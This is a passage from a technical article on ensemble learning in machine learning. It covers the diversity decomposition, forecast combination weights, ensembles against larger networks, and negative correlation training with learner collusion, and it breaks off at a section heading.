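Non-convex losses have no such guarantee. Mattei and Garreau used an existing dataset in which about 450 people had guessed the audience scores, out of 100, of 20 upcoming films. For three of the films, they drew random crowds of 1 to 50 guesses and scored the mean guess. Its squared error fell as the crowd grew for all three. They also used two robust losses, set to be convex for errors below 10 points and concave above. These losses fell only for *Ghost in the Shell*. For the other two films, the crowd's average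 was more than 10 points off, and the mean guess converged on a wrong score as the crowd grew.

An experiment on skin lesions shows the same split for error rates. Mattei and Garreau trained a small network to tell melanomas from benign growths and made an ensemble by switching off random parts of it at prediction time. On the 443 test images, cross-entropy fell steadily as they added members, but accuracy had no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the rest. They prove that, under regularity conditions, accuracy eventually follows this pattern for every ensemble of independent members that averages its scores.

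Majority votes can tie when the number of voters is even, as Condorcet noticed. In the earlier example of independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, adding a fourth voter lowers the probability of a correct strict majority from 64.8% to 47.5%, because three of the four must now be right. If a coin decides ties, the fourth voter makes no difference, but a fifth helps, so it makes sense to add voters in pairs.

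### How many members to train

The correlation formula implies that m members capture a share 1 − 1/m of the gain that an unlimited ensemble would give over a single member. Four members get 75% and eight get 87.5%, so four should get about 86% of the eight-member gain. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) evaluates every subset of eight copies of TabICLv2, a neural network for tabular data, on 255 datasets. Every added member improved the average score, and four gave about 85% of the eight-member gain, although the scores were not plain squared errors. The later members mostly made the result depend less on which copies were included.

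*Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025), a study of predicting soil properties, reports that gains level off after about 16 networks in tests with up to 64. By the formula, 16 members should give about 94% of the possible gain.

The formula also lets a developer predict a larger ensemble's diversity from a small one's. Multiplying the measured diversity by m/(m − 1) estimates the diversity of an ensemble with unlimited members. If two networks have a diversity of 1.5, the limit is about 3, and five networks should reach about 2.4. The further improvement available from adding members is the measured diversity divided by m − 1. For five members with a diversity of 2.4 this is 0.6, which a developer can compare with the cost of training more. These estimates don't require labels.

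For squared error and exchangeable members, the forecast is right on average. For cross-entropy with the product rule it is an approximation, most accurate when the members' predictions are close together. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* applies the correction to language models, for instance by doubling the diversity of a pair. Its 72 comparisons of public models use web text from August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the corrected diversity by 24% to 37%, depending on the model family. The corrected diversity changed little beyond about 16 tokens of context, and was higher on specialised material such as chess games and Lean proofs.

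The same experiments show how the members' training history limits the gain. Models that branched off from one partly trained model and then trained separately were predictably less diverse the later they branched. Branching saves computing because the members share the early training, but it also makes them more correlated, which adding more members cannot offset.

An extreme version of this is the snapshot ensemble, whose members are copies of a model saved during a single training run. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025), a snapshot ensemble's test accuracy levelled off as members were added, while an ensemble made by adding random noise kept improving. The paper attributes the plateau to the snapshots' low diversity.

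Training each member on less data lowers the correlation between members. In *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators*, Koriyama, Patil and colleagues (2024) analyse ensembles of regression models that are each trained on a random subsample of the cases. They assume a linear relationship, normally distributed features, and many features relative to the number of cases. For a fixed subsample size, the risk falls steadily as members are added. The risk also depends on the subsample size, because smaller subsamples overlap less, which makes the members less alike, but they also give each member less to learn from.

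When the individual models have almost no regularisation (a penalty that keeps the fitted coefficients small), the best subsample size for a very large ensemble tends to be smaller than the number of features. A single model trained on so little data would usually be a poor choice. Choosing the subsample size and the penalty together can give the ensemble a much lower risk than the best single penalised model trained on all the data.

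## Comparing the ensemble with its best member and with one larger model

The identity compares an ensemble with a member picked at random, but in practice the alternative is usually the best member or one larger model. The ensemble has lower risk than either of these only if its diversity exceeds the difference between the average member risk and that model's risk.

### When the ensemble beats its best member

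The ensemble's loss is the average member loss minus diversity, so it is below the best member's loss exactly when

diversity > average member loss − best member loss

Suppose the truth is 10 and three members predict 10, 12 and 17. Their squared losses are 0, 4 and 49, which average 17.67. The mean prediction is 13, so the diversity is (9 + 1 + 16)/3 = 8.67 and the ensemble's loss is 9. That is about half the average member's loss, but the first member has zero loss. The ensemble would need a diversity above 17.67 to beat it, which is impossible because the ensemble's loss would then be negative.

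The developer can measure both sides of the inequality over a whole test set. If the ensemble averages probabilities and is scored by log loss, the Jensen gap replaces diversity.

With two equally weighted members and squared error, diversity is a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions, and the average member risk exceeds the better member's risk by half the gap between their risks. Averaging therefore beats the better member only if the mean squared difference is more than twice the gap in risk. If the members' risks are 5.0 and 5.6, the mean squared difference must exceed 1.2.

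Tieman and Markou grouped language models in fives, choosing the groups for diversity, and a plurality vote answered 6.6 fewer questions per 100 correctly than the best member. This deficit was only 0.85 questions smaller than in unselected groups of similar ability.

### The best weights for two predictors

When one member is better than another, the ensemble can give it more weight. Take two unbiased predictors whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, so their variances are 1 and 2.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.75. The equal average has variance

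(1 + 2.25 + 2 × 0.75)/4 = 1.19

which is worse than the better predictor alone. If the errors are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and the equal average has a variance of 0.81, which is better than either predictor.

Now let the first predictor have weight w and the second 1 − w. Writing v₁ and v₂ for the variances and c for the covariance, the variance of the combination is

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c

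Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (v₂ − c)/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

With a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the first predictor is 1.5/1.75 = 0.86, which leaves 0.14 for the second, and the variance of the weighted average is 0.96. The table shows how these results change with the correlation.

| Correlation | Variance of equal average | Best weights | Variance with best weights |
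|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.67 | 1.31 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.24 and −0.24 | 0.95 |

The equal average beats the better predictor only when the correlation is below 0.25. The best weights never do worse than the better predictor, but at a correlation of 0.5 they reduce its variance by only 4%. The second predictor adds nothing when the correlation equals the ratio of the two standard deviations, 1/1.5 = 0.67. Above that, its best weight is negative, because the errors are so similar that subtracting some of the worse prediction cancels part of the better one's error. In the weighted form of the identity, diversity can be negative when a weight is negative.

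### Choosing from little data

These weights assume that we know the variances and the covariance, but in practice we have to estimate them. A weight that is off by δ adds Dδ² to the variance, where D is the mean squared difference between the two predictions, here 1.75. Using a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.86 adds about 0.04, which makes the combination slightly worse than the better predictor alone.

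If the errors are normally distributed and we fit the weight on n past cases, the expected variance is 1 + 1/(n − 2) times the best achievable variance. In the example with correlation 0.5, fitted weights beat the better predictor on average only when we have more than 29 cases. But that comparison assumes we already know which predictor is better. With 12 cases, the worse one has the lower past error about 6% of the time.

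The next table compares the strategies for 12 past cases and a correlation of 0.5. The last column covers two equally good predictors.

| Strategy | Variance, standard deviations 1 and 1.5 | Variance, standard deviations 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Fitted weights | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| Predictor with the lower past error | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Best weights, if known | 0.96 | 0.75 |

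Equal weights are the worst choice when the predictors differ this much in quality, but no other weights can do better when the predictors are equally good. Fitting the weights also increases the variance more as the number of members grows. With m members and n cases, it multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)/(n − m), so fitting weights for 20 models nearly doubles the variance on 40 cases but adds only 0.2% on 10,000 cases.

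Economists often have few past cases, and they have known for decades that simple averages are hard to beat, which they call the "forecast combination puzzle". In 2009, Smith and Wallis attributed it to uncertainty in the estimated weights. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), their analysis shows that a simple average can do better than fitted weights when the best weights are close to equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the estimated weights were often further from the best ones than equal weights were. It also describes work by Elliott showing that even the largest possible gain from the best weights is often smaller than the estimation error.

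*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives another reason why the choice of weights can seem not to matter. When two combinations use the same models with different weights, the variability in the models can easily exceed the difference due to the weights, so a test can distinguish the combinations only if their weights are surprisingly far apart.

One remedy, proposed by Bates and Granger in 1969, is to weight each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared error and ignore the correlations. This requires no estimate of the covariance. In the example it gives weights of 0.69 and 0.31 and, at a correlation of 0.5, a variance of 1.01, which is close to the better predictor's. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research on combining forecasts, reports that large follow-up studies found such weights more successful than weights that tried to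 account for correlations. Other remedies forbid negative weights or pull the fitted weights towards equality.

Picking the best member from many candidates has a similar problem. Suppose 20 models are equally good and their measured risks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.19 below the true risk, which gives that model an unfair advantage over an ensemble scored on the same cases. Tieman and Markou avoided this by scoring the best member on separate questions.

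### Four networks against one larger network

As with its best member, an ensemble beats one larger model exactly when its diversity exceeds the average member's loss minus the larger model's loss. This comparison became prominent in deep learning because larger networks kept getting better, while ensembles multiplied the compute needed to train and run a network.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a deep ensemble offers anything that a single network of similar accuracy doesn't. They collected 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. They also trained five copies each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three architectures on ImageNet, then made ensembles by averaging the probabilities of four copies.

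Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet18s with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test images and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected in the same way. They then measured how much each option improved on a single ResNet18 for each image. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of matched performance. Ensembling and widening therefore helped mostly on the same images. Because the comparison matched the options on performance rather than compute, it doesn't show which needed less compute.

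They also tested the belief that ensembles are especially robust to unfamiliar data. Among single networks, performance on familiar images largely predicts performance on shifted ones. The ensembles followed the same trend for error rate, log loss, Brier score and calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies). Ensembles that mixed architectures of similar accuracy did no better.

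Abe and colleagues still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, because training one model to match an ensemble isn't always easy. They also caution that their findings may not apply to random forests or boosted trees.

### Theory of ensembles at a fixed size

Two theoretical papers use random-feature regression to explain why the gains can be so similar. This model is a simplified neural network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, so training fits only the final weights. The number of features is the width of that first layer, and a model with more features is larger.

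In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study models with more features than training cases, which can fit the training data exactly. They prove that averaging infinitely many such models gives the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide model.

A bias-variance argument extends this to a limited number of features. All the models share the same central prediction, so the ensemble and the larger model can differ in risk only through their variance. Averaging four independent members divides the variance due to the random features by 4. Giving one model four times as many features also divides it by about 4, because this variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features. If a model with 1,000 features has a variance of 0.4, the average of four such models has 0.1, and one model with 4,000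 features has about 0.1.

Dern and colleagues found a similar result in experiments with ordinary neural networks. On 12,000 California house prices, ensembles of small networks had roughly the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters. The theoretical equivalence is exact only without a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the weights). With a small penalty, the difference between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

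Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, divide a fixed number of features equally among K models trained on the same data and tune the ridge penalty separately for each K. They find that the lowest achievable risk rises with K, so one large model is best. The proof adjusts the penalty to hold the bias constant and shows that enlarging a model then reduces variance faster than adding members does. An ensemble of smaller models can have lower risk than the large model only if it has more features in total, and even then it may not.

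If every member has many more features than there are training cases, the risk depends almost entirely on the total number of features, so splitting them among members raises it only slightly. In a test with 1,024 features on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the error rose noticeably only when each member had about as many features as there were training cases, or fewer.

When the members are small relative to the data, splitting the features among more members can lead to a much higher error than using larger models. Ruben and colleagues derive how fast the error falls as the total number of features grows, and fit the formula to MNIST. By their figures, increasing the total 100-fold reduces the error to about 15% of its previous value if all the new features go into larger models, but to about 39% if the ensemble gets ten times as many members, each ten times as large.

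These results apply when the members differ only in their random features. In Koriyama and colleagues' analysis, each member trains on a different subsample of the cases, and a jointly tuned ensemble can beat the best single penalised model. Unlike real networks, random-feature models can't learn new features from data. Ruben and colleagues suggest that if a well-tuned deep ensemble beats one larger network, feature learning is the reason.

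### Tests on language models

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They studied how to train language models when compute is plentiful but text is scarce, because spending on training compute grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows about 3%. They fixed the training data at 200 million tokens (word fragments) and set no limit on compute.

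With ordinary settings, larger models eventually overfitted, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this by tuning the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the weight decay, a penalty similar to ridge. The loss then fell steadily with size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, combined by averaging logits, approached a limit of 3.34 as members were added, and three members were enough to beat the single model's limit. Tuning the members for use in a large ensemble reduced the ensemble's limit to 3.27. These members were trained with more passes and less weight decay, so each overfitted more, but averaging removes much of the extra variance.

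The limits are extrapolations, and the single model's limit is based on four model sizes. Repeating the fit with three random seeds changed that limit by at most 0.02, much less than the gap between the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier theory: a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, and independently trained members happen to learn different ones. This agrees with Ruben and colleagues' suggestion about feature learning.

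These comparisons depend on the cap on the single model's size. In simulations from *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, ensembles lost their advantage at large budgets when the cap on the single model's width rose from 256 to 4,096.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares pairs and triples of models with single models, matching compute in two ways. The first comparison gives the larger model the same training data and as many parameters as the whole ensemble, so both take about the same compute to train and run. The second matches only training compute and trains the larger model on more data. For an ensemble of four, the larger model has twice as many parameters as one member and trains on twice as much data, so the ensemble takes about twice as much compute to run.

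In both comparisons, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew, because the benefit of a larger model falls faster with size than diversity does. If the loss that a larger model could still remove is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.25, which is near the middle of the fitted range, doubling the model removes 16% of this loss. A pair of models therefore has a lower loss than the doubled model if the pair's diversity is more than 16% of this loss. Diversity becomes a larger share of this loss as models grow, so the pair eventually has the lower loss if the trends continue.

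On specialised text, where diversity can be several times higher, ensembles from some model families already beat the larger model. A team whose models will mostly process ordinary text can't assume that an ensemble is the better use of a training budget. It can test this by comparing an ensemble of two small models with one larger model before committing to a large run.

### Where an ensemble still wins

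The case for an ensemble is strongest when the models already exist and the user can't train a larger one. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), five ready-made open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters worked together to improve programs for 21 machine-learning competitions. The group's final program was better than the average small model's in 20 of them, with a median improvement of 25.4%. It was 5.8% better than the best small model's, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The group therefore did about as well as its best member, and no one had to know beforehand which model that was. It beat a model with 70 billion parameters by 16.7% and came within 7.1% of one with 122 billion. The models improved programs together instead of averaging predictions, so the identity doesn't explain the gain.

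Ensembles are also easy to train and run in parallel, because the members don't need to communicate until their predictions are combined. A team with many separate machines may be able to train five networks but not one network five times as large. Ruben and colleagues' results suggest that using an ensemble instead of one larger model sacrifices little accuracy when the members are large relative to the data. They also found that ensembles came close to their best performance over a wider range of ridge penalties, which makes them safer when careful tuning isn't possible.

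Ensembles are also useful when training data is scarce, and users can get most of the benefit without running every member. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, a technique called distillation. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain over the best single model of that size, and it beat the estimated limit for single models trained directly on the data. The developer still has to train the ensemble, but users run only one small model.

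Many people also use ensembles to measure uncertainty, assuming that members disagree where the model lacks knowledge, but the evidence for this is mixed. Abe and colleagues found that members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but the individual networks were also less certain about those images. Among images with the same average individual uncertainty, members disagreed almost equally on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Dern and colleagues prove that in their models, the variance among members measures how much a prediction would be expected to change if the model became infinitely wide. This variance matches a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features.

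The language-model results are more favourable. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* estimates the avoidable error in each context by comparing a model's predictions with those of a fixed reference model, such as a 72-billion-parameter model for the Qwen family. For the larger public models, disagreement among members predicted this error better than a single model's own uncertainty did. But most of the reference models are larger models, so the test is largely of whether disagreement predicts where a larger model would give a different prediction, which is what Dern and colleagues say the variance measures.

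## Training members to disagree more

Because the identity subtracts diversity, researchers have tried since the 1990s to train ensemble members to disagree. But this usually raises the members' average loss too, so the ensemble improves only if diversity rises by more. Training for diversity can help ensembles of small networks, but it has mostly failed with large ones.

### Average loss against diversity

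*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* illustrates the trade-off by plotting each ensemble as a point, with diversity on the horizontal axis and average member loss on the vertical axis. Ensembles with the same loss lie on the same diagonal line, because raising both quantities equally leaves their difference, the ensemble loss, unchanged. Lines closer to the bottom right corner represent lower ensemble loss.

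In the earlier table with a truth of 10, spreading the predictions from 8, 11 and 14 to 5, 11 and 17 raises diversity and average member risk by the same amount, so ensemble risk stays the same. The predictions 8, 11 and 20 are more diverse still, but their ensemble risk is higher. For classifiers that average probabilities and use log loss, the Jensen gap takes the place of diversity.

A little calculus shows which moves help under squared error. Raising one member's prediction qᵢ by a small amount δ changes the average loss by 2(qᵢ − y)δ/m and the diversity by 2(qᵢ − q̄)δ/m. The ensemble's loss changes by the difference between them:

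2(q̄ − y)δ/m

The member's own prediction has dropped out, so a small move helps if it brings the ensemble closer to the truth, whether it raises or lowers diversity. In the example, the mean of 8, 11 and 14 is 11, which is 1 too high. Lowering the first member to 7 and raising the third to 15 each increase diversity from 6 to 8.22, but the first change cuts the ensemble's loss from 1 to 0.44 and the second increases it to 1.78. Diversity alone can't distinguish the two moves, so any training method that uses it also needs the labels.

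### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, trained all the networks in an ensemble at the same time and added a penalty to each network's squared error. The penalty multiplies the network's deviation from the ensemble's mean prediction, qᵢ − q̄, by the sum of the other networks' deviations. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the other networks' deviations add up to −(qᵢ − q̄), and the penalty equals −(qᵢ − q̄)². The penalty therefore lowers a network's training loss more the further its prediction is from the ensemble's.

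Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, connected this method to Krogh and Vedelsby's equation. They showed that, apart from a constant factor, it trains the networks on

average member loss − λ × diversity

where λ sets the strength of the diversity term. The original derivation had treated the ensemble's prediction as a constant in one step and as a variable in a later one. Brown and colleagues found that this inconsistency happened to supply the terms that make the method work.

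The effect of λ is easiest to see in the error signal, the quantity that training tries to push to zero for each network:

(qᵢ − y) − λ(qᵢ − q̄)

With λ = 0, each network's signal is its own error, and the networks train independently. With λ = 1, the signal is q̄ − y, the error of the ensemble. In this case, called joint training, every network receives the same signal, and the ensemble trains as one large network whose last step is an average.

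In an example from Brown and colleagues, one of five networks predicts 8, the ensemble predicts 3, and the truth is 4. Independent training lowers the 8 towards 4, which pulls the ensemble further below the truth. Joint training raises the 8 because the ensemble's prediction is too low. The two effects cancel at λ = 0.8.

*To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019) applies the same objective to classifiers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its matching combining rule. The training loss is then a weighted average of the members' mean loss and the ensemble's loss.

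Brown and colleagues found that a λ slightly below 1 worked well for small networks, although joint training seems the obvious choice because the developer cares about the ensemble's loss. On a chemistry dataset of 6,912 compounds, they trained 12 networks with six hidden units each and chose λ = 0.92 on validation data. The test error was 0.587, compared with 0.769 for independent training and 0.601 for a Gaussian process, the best method in an earlier study of the same data. Their method also beat bagging and boosting on a synthetic dataset but did worse than both on Boston house prices.

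The gain from the diversity term shrank as the networks grew. On the chemistry data, six networks with two hidden units and a well-chosen λ matched six networks with 12 hidden units. On the house prices, five networks with 50 hidden units had an error of 0.0313 with the diversity term and 0.0319 without it, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Brown and colleagues recommended ten or more networks with only two to five hidden units each.

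Reeve and Brown (2018) show in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* that the diversity term acts as regularisation in reverse, giving the ensemble more capacity to fit its data. This helps when the networks are too simple for the task, but large networks already have plenty of capacity.

### Learner collusion

Joint training also has a flaw that Jeffares and colleagues named "learner collusion". Suppose two members make the same prediction q. Shift one up by c and the other down by c. Their average loss becomes

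½(q + c − y)² + ½(q − c − y)² = (q − y)² + c²

and their diversity rises from 0 to c². The ensemble still predicts q, so its loss is the same as before. For example, if both members predict 11 and the truth is 10, a shift of 5 gives predictions of 16 and 6. The average loss goes from 1 to 26 and the diversity from 0 to 25. By the usual measure this ensemble is very diverse, but it is still one model with an offset added and subtracted.

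Under independent training, a shift of c = 5 adds 25 to the training loss, so training removes it. With a diversity term, the shift adds (1 − λ)c², which is 2.5 at λ = 0.9 and 0 at λ = 1. When λ is above 1, the training loss falls without limit as the members move apart. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this happens for any continuous loss that can grow without bound, so λ must not exceed 1.

Brown and colleagues had derived a looser limit on λ of m/(m − 1), which is 2 for a pair of networks. Their limit is looser because they considered only one network's output changing at a time, and the objective breaks down at a smaller λ when two networks move in opposite directions. They acknowledged that the limit might not be tight and suggested λ = 1 as a rule of thumb.

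Offsets that cancel don't worsen the training loss, but they satisfy the diversity term without the independent errors that make averaging useful. Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of this in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression datasets, varying λ from 0 to 1.

- Diversity on test data stayed low for most values of λ, then shot up close to 1, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error.
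- Subtracting each member's constant offset removed about half of the diversity at λ = 1 without changing any of the ensemble's predictions. Offsets that vary from case to case could account for some of the rest.
- Removing some of the members at random raised the error sharply when λ was close to 1 and hardly at all otherwise, as one would expect if the members relied on one another's offsets to cancel.

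Jeffares and colleagues show that the objective is equivalent to training each member separately towards a target that shifts to compensate for the ensemble's error. If the ensemble predicts 12 and the truth is 10, the target is 8 at λ = 0.75 and −8 at λ = 0.99. The shift grows without limit as λ approaches 1, which explains the sudden rise there.

They also compared joint and independent training on ImageNet, using eight network architectures. Both kinds of ensemble averaged their members' probabilities. Independent training did better with all eight, by 4 to 14 percentage points. The table shows four of the eight architectures.

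| Members | Accuracy, independent training | Accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × ResNet-18 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| 3 × ResNet-34 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| 3 × DenseNet | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| 5 × SqueezeNet | 56.3% | 42.7% |

On smaller image datasets, jointly trained ensembles had a larger gap between training and test loss. But collusion barely changed the test error on one of the four regression datasets, where a single feature seemed to carry nearly all the useful information. Intermediate values of λ gave the lowest test loss for ensembles of simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, so some joint training may help weak members.

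Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by leaving random members out of each training step, so that other members would not reliably cancel any one member's offset. This reduced diversity, as they had hoped, but each member trained on less data and performed worse, which eliminated the benefit.

### Small and large networks

Collusion is specific to training on the ensemble's loss. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham asked more broadly whether any pressure towards diversity helps a deep ensemble of classifiers. They trained 574 ensembles with an extra loss term of varying strength that encouraged disagreement in some and discouraged it in others.

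Encouraging diversity could improve ensembles of small networks, as the older literature would predict. It made ensembles of large networks worse, because their average loss rose by more than their diversity did. Discouraging diversity in large networks was often harmless and sometimes helped. On the chart, those ensembles moved left and down, and their average loss fell by at least as much as their diversity.

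A large classifier typically gives one class a probability close to 1. When several such members are right, their probabilities for the correct class can't go much higher, so they can disagree more only if some become less sure of it, which lowers the mean.

The next table shows this for a two-class problem with four members that average their probabilities. In the first and third rows, one member lowers its probability for its preferred class from 0.99 to 0.60. In the second row, two members raise their probability for one class from 0.5 to 0.8, and the other two lower theirs from 0.5 to 0.2. The last three columns show the rounded changes in log loss and in the Jensen gap.

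| Members before the change | Average loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.99 to the right class | +0.125 | +0.022 | +0.104 |
| All give 0.50 to each class | +0.223 | +0.223 | 0 |
| All give 0.99 to the wrong class | −0.922 | +1.453 | −2.375 |

Disagreement does no harm when the members are unsure, hurts when they are confident and right, and helps a lot when they are confident and wrong. In the table, the benefit when they are confident and wrong is 23 times the harm when they are confident and right, so this kind of disagreement helps overall if the members are wrong on more than about 4% of their confident predictions. Large networks usually fit nearly all of their training examples, so a diversity term in the training loss acts mostly on cases where the members are confident and right.

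Averaging log-odds removes the obstacle, because log-odds can rise or fall without limit. But moving two members' log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, so the members can collude again. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training also did badly when they averaged the networks' raw scores.

### Randomness that pays for itself

Random forests also gain from using trees that are individually worse but more diverse. Suppose bagged trees have v = 4 and r = 0.5, and choosing features at random raises v to 5 but lowers r to 0.3. By the earlier formula, rv + (1 − r)v/m, the variance of an ensemble with many trees falls from about 2 to about 1.5.

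| Trees | Variance, bagging | Variance, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 30 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The forest performs worse with one tree, equally well with three, and better with more than three. Wood and colleagues saw the same crossover on handwritten digits. Training members to disagree more helps if it lowers rv without adding much bias, and if the ensemble is large enough to average away the extra variance.

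Bagging, which trains each member on a different sample of the data, works under similar conditions. Leo Breiman, who introduced it in 1996, argued that it helps when a small change in the training data produces a very different model, and that it can make a stable method slightly worse. Deep decision trees are unstable in this sense and still fit their own sample closely, so bagging does them little harm.

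Training neural networks on bootstrap samples usually raises their average risk by more than it increases diversity. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training cases, and the random starting weights already make the networks differ. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that resampling the data is often detrimental for deep networks. Jeffares and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to prevent collusion by leaving members out of some training steps, which amounts to giving each member a smaller sample.

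### Mixing architectures

Using different architectures can make members disagree without making any of them worse. Abe and three colleagues tested how much this helps by forming more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 networks that varied in architecture and training method. Mixing different networks helped somewhat, but using larger, more accurate networks helped far more, even though such networks often disagreed much less. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from stronger members than from more varied ones.

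Mixing works best when the candidates are about equally good and make different mistakes, as in the earlier example with two predictors. It can suit tabular data, where different kinds of model often perform about equally well.

Rojas and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling*, compared choosing members for diversity with choosing them for accuracy. They averaged the networks' weights instead of their predictions, which produces a single model, so the ensemble identity holds only approximately. Each of their 40 trials used 40 networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. One method repeatedly added the network that most improved validation accuracy. Another ranked the networks by how few errors they shared with the current average and added the first that brought any improvement.

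The accuracy-based method picked unusually diverse networks in its first few steps, so diversity was useful. But the method that directly chose the most diverse networks improved more slowly and had lower final validation accuracy. Its final accuracy on images from an unfamiliar source was also lower on average, though that difference was within the margin of error.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

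Newer studies have mostly confirmed that more disagreement isn't enough to improve an ensemble, including in settings very different from the image classification of earlier work. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tested ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Several ways of making the members more diverse, such as training them on different subsets of the images, did not improve the ensemble on their own.

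*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) compared groups of five models at detecting network intrusions. Five neural networks disagreed most and missed the largest share of attacks, 1.86%. Five copies of LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, disagreed little and missed 1.12%. A mixed group missed 1.18%, with an uncertainty of 0.3 points, so it was not measurably worse than LightGBM. The paper weighted the models' predictions based on each model's marginal contribution, and the identity does not cover this weighting.

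Models with different architectures don't always make different predictions. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined six neural networks with different architectures, all pretrained on many tables to make predictions on new ones. Their predictions on 153 datasets were nearly redundant, which left little for an ensemble to gain. Choosing among them still mattered, because each was the most accurate on some datasets, and the best and worst were more than 5 percentage points apart on 24% of datasets. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that architecture family was the main source of shared errors among models that answer questions about images. It therefore helps to measure how often candidate models fail together before relying on their architectural variety.

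Where models differ matters as much as how much they differ. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared internal representations across 91 pairs of language models. Their representations differed most on problems the models solved and least on problems they failed, which is the opposite of what an ensemble needs. Representations are only an indirect guide to the answers, though, and the paper recommends choosing members by their outputs on hard problems.

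Methods that save computing by sharing weights between members can lose almost all diversity. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives each member a small adjustment to one shared set of weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested four members on handwritten digits and found that they almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar inputs, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still treats independently trained deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods of estimating uncertainty.

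Some evidence points to a benefit that does not show up in tests on familiar data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Zhang and Bottou in which ensembles of small networks clearly beat one larger network on unfamiliar data, although the two did about equally well on familiar data. This conflicts with the 2022 comparison by Abe and colleagues, in which ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. The 2026 paper also cites a result that improving the members' training helped more than adding members.

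Boosting, an established way to make members differ usefully, trains each new member more heavily on the mistakes of the previous ones. Large networks make few mistakes on their training data, so boosting soon runs out of examples to learn from, and the paper warns that the new member may learn accidental patterns instead. It calls the general problem of encouraging useful diversity in individual members "still quite open".

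## Checking a published argument that an ensemble reduces risk

Papers often cite Wood and colleagues' decomposition as a reason to expect an ensemble to do well. The citation supports that conclusion only if the paper's loss, combining rule and comparison match those in the theorem. A good example to check closely is *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (June 2026), in which Matthew Aitchison and three colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic ask which language models to combine when predicting world events.

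### Five models and 113 questions

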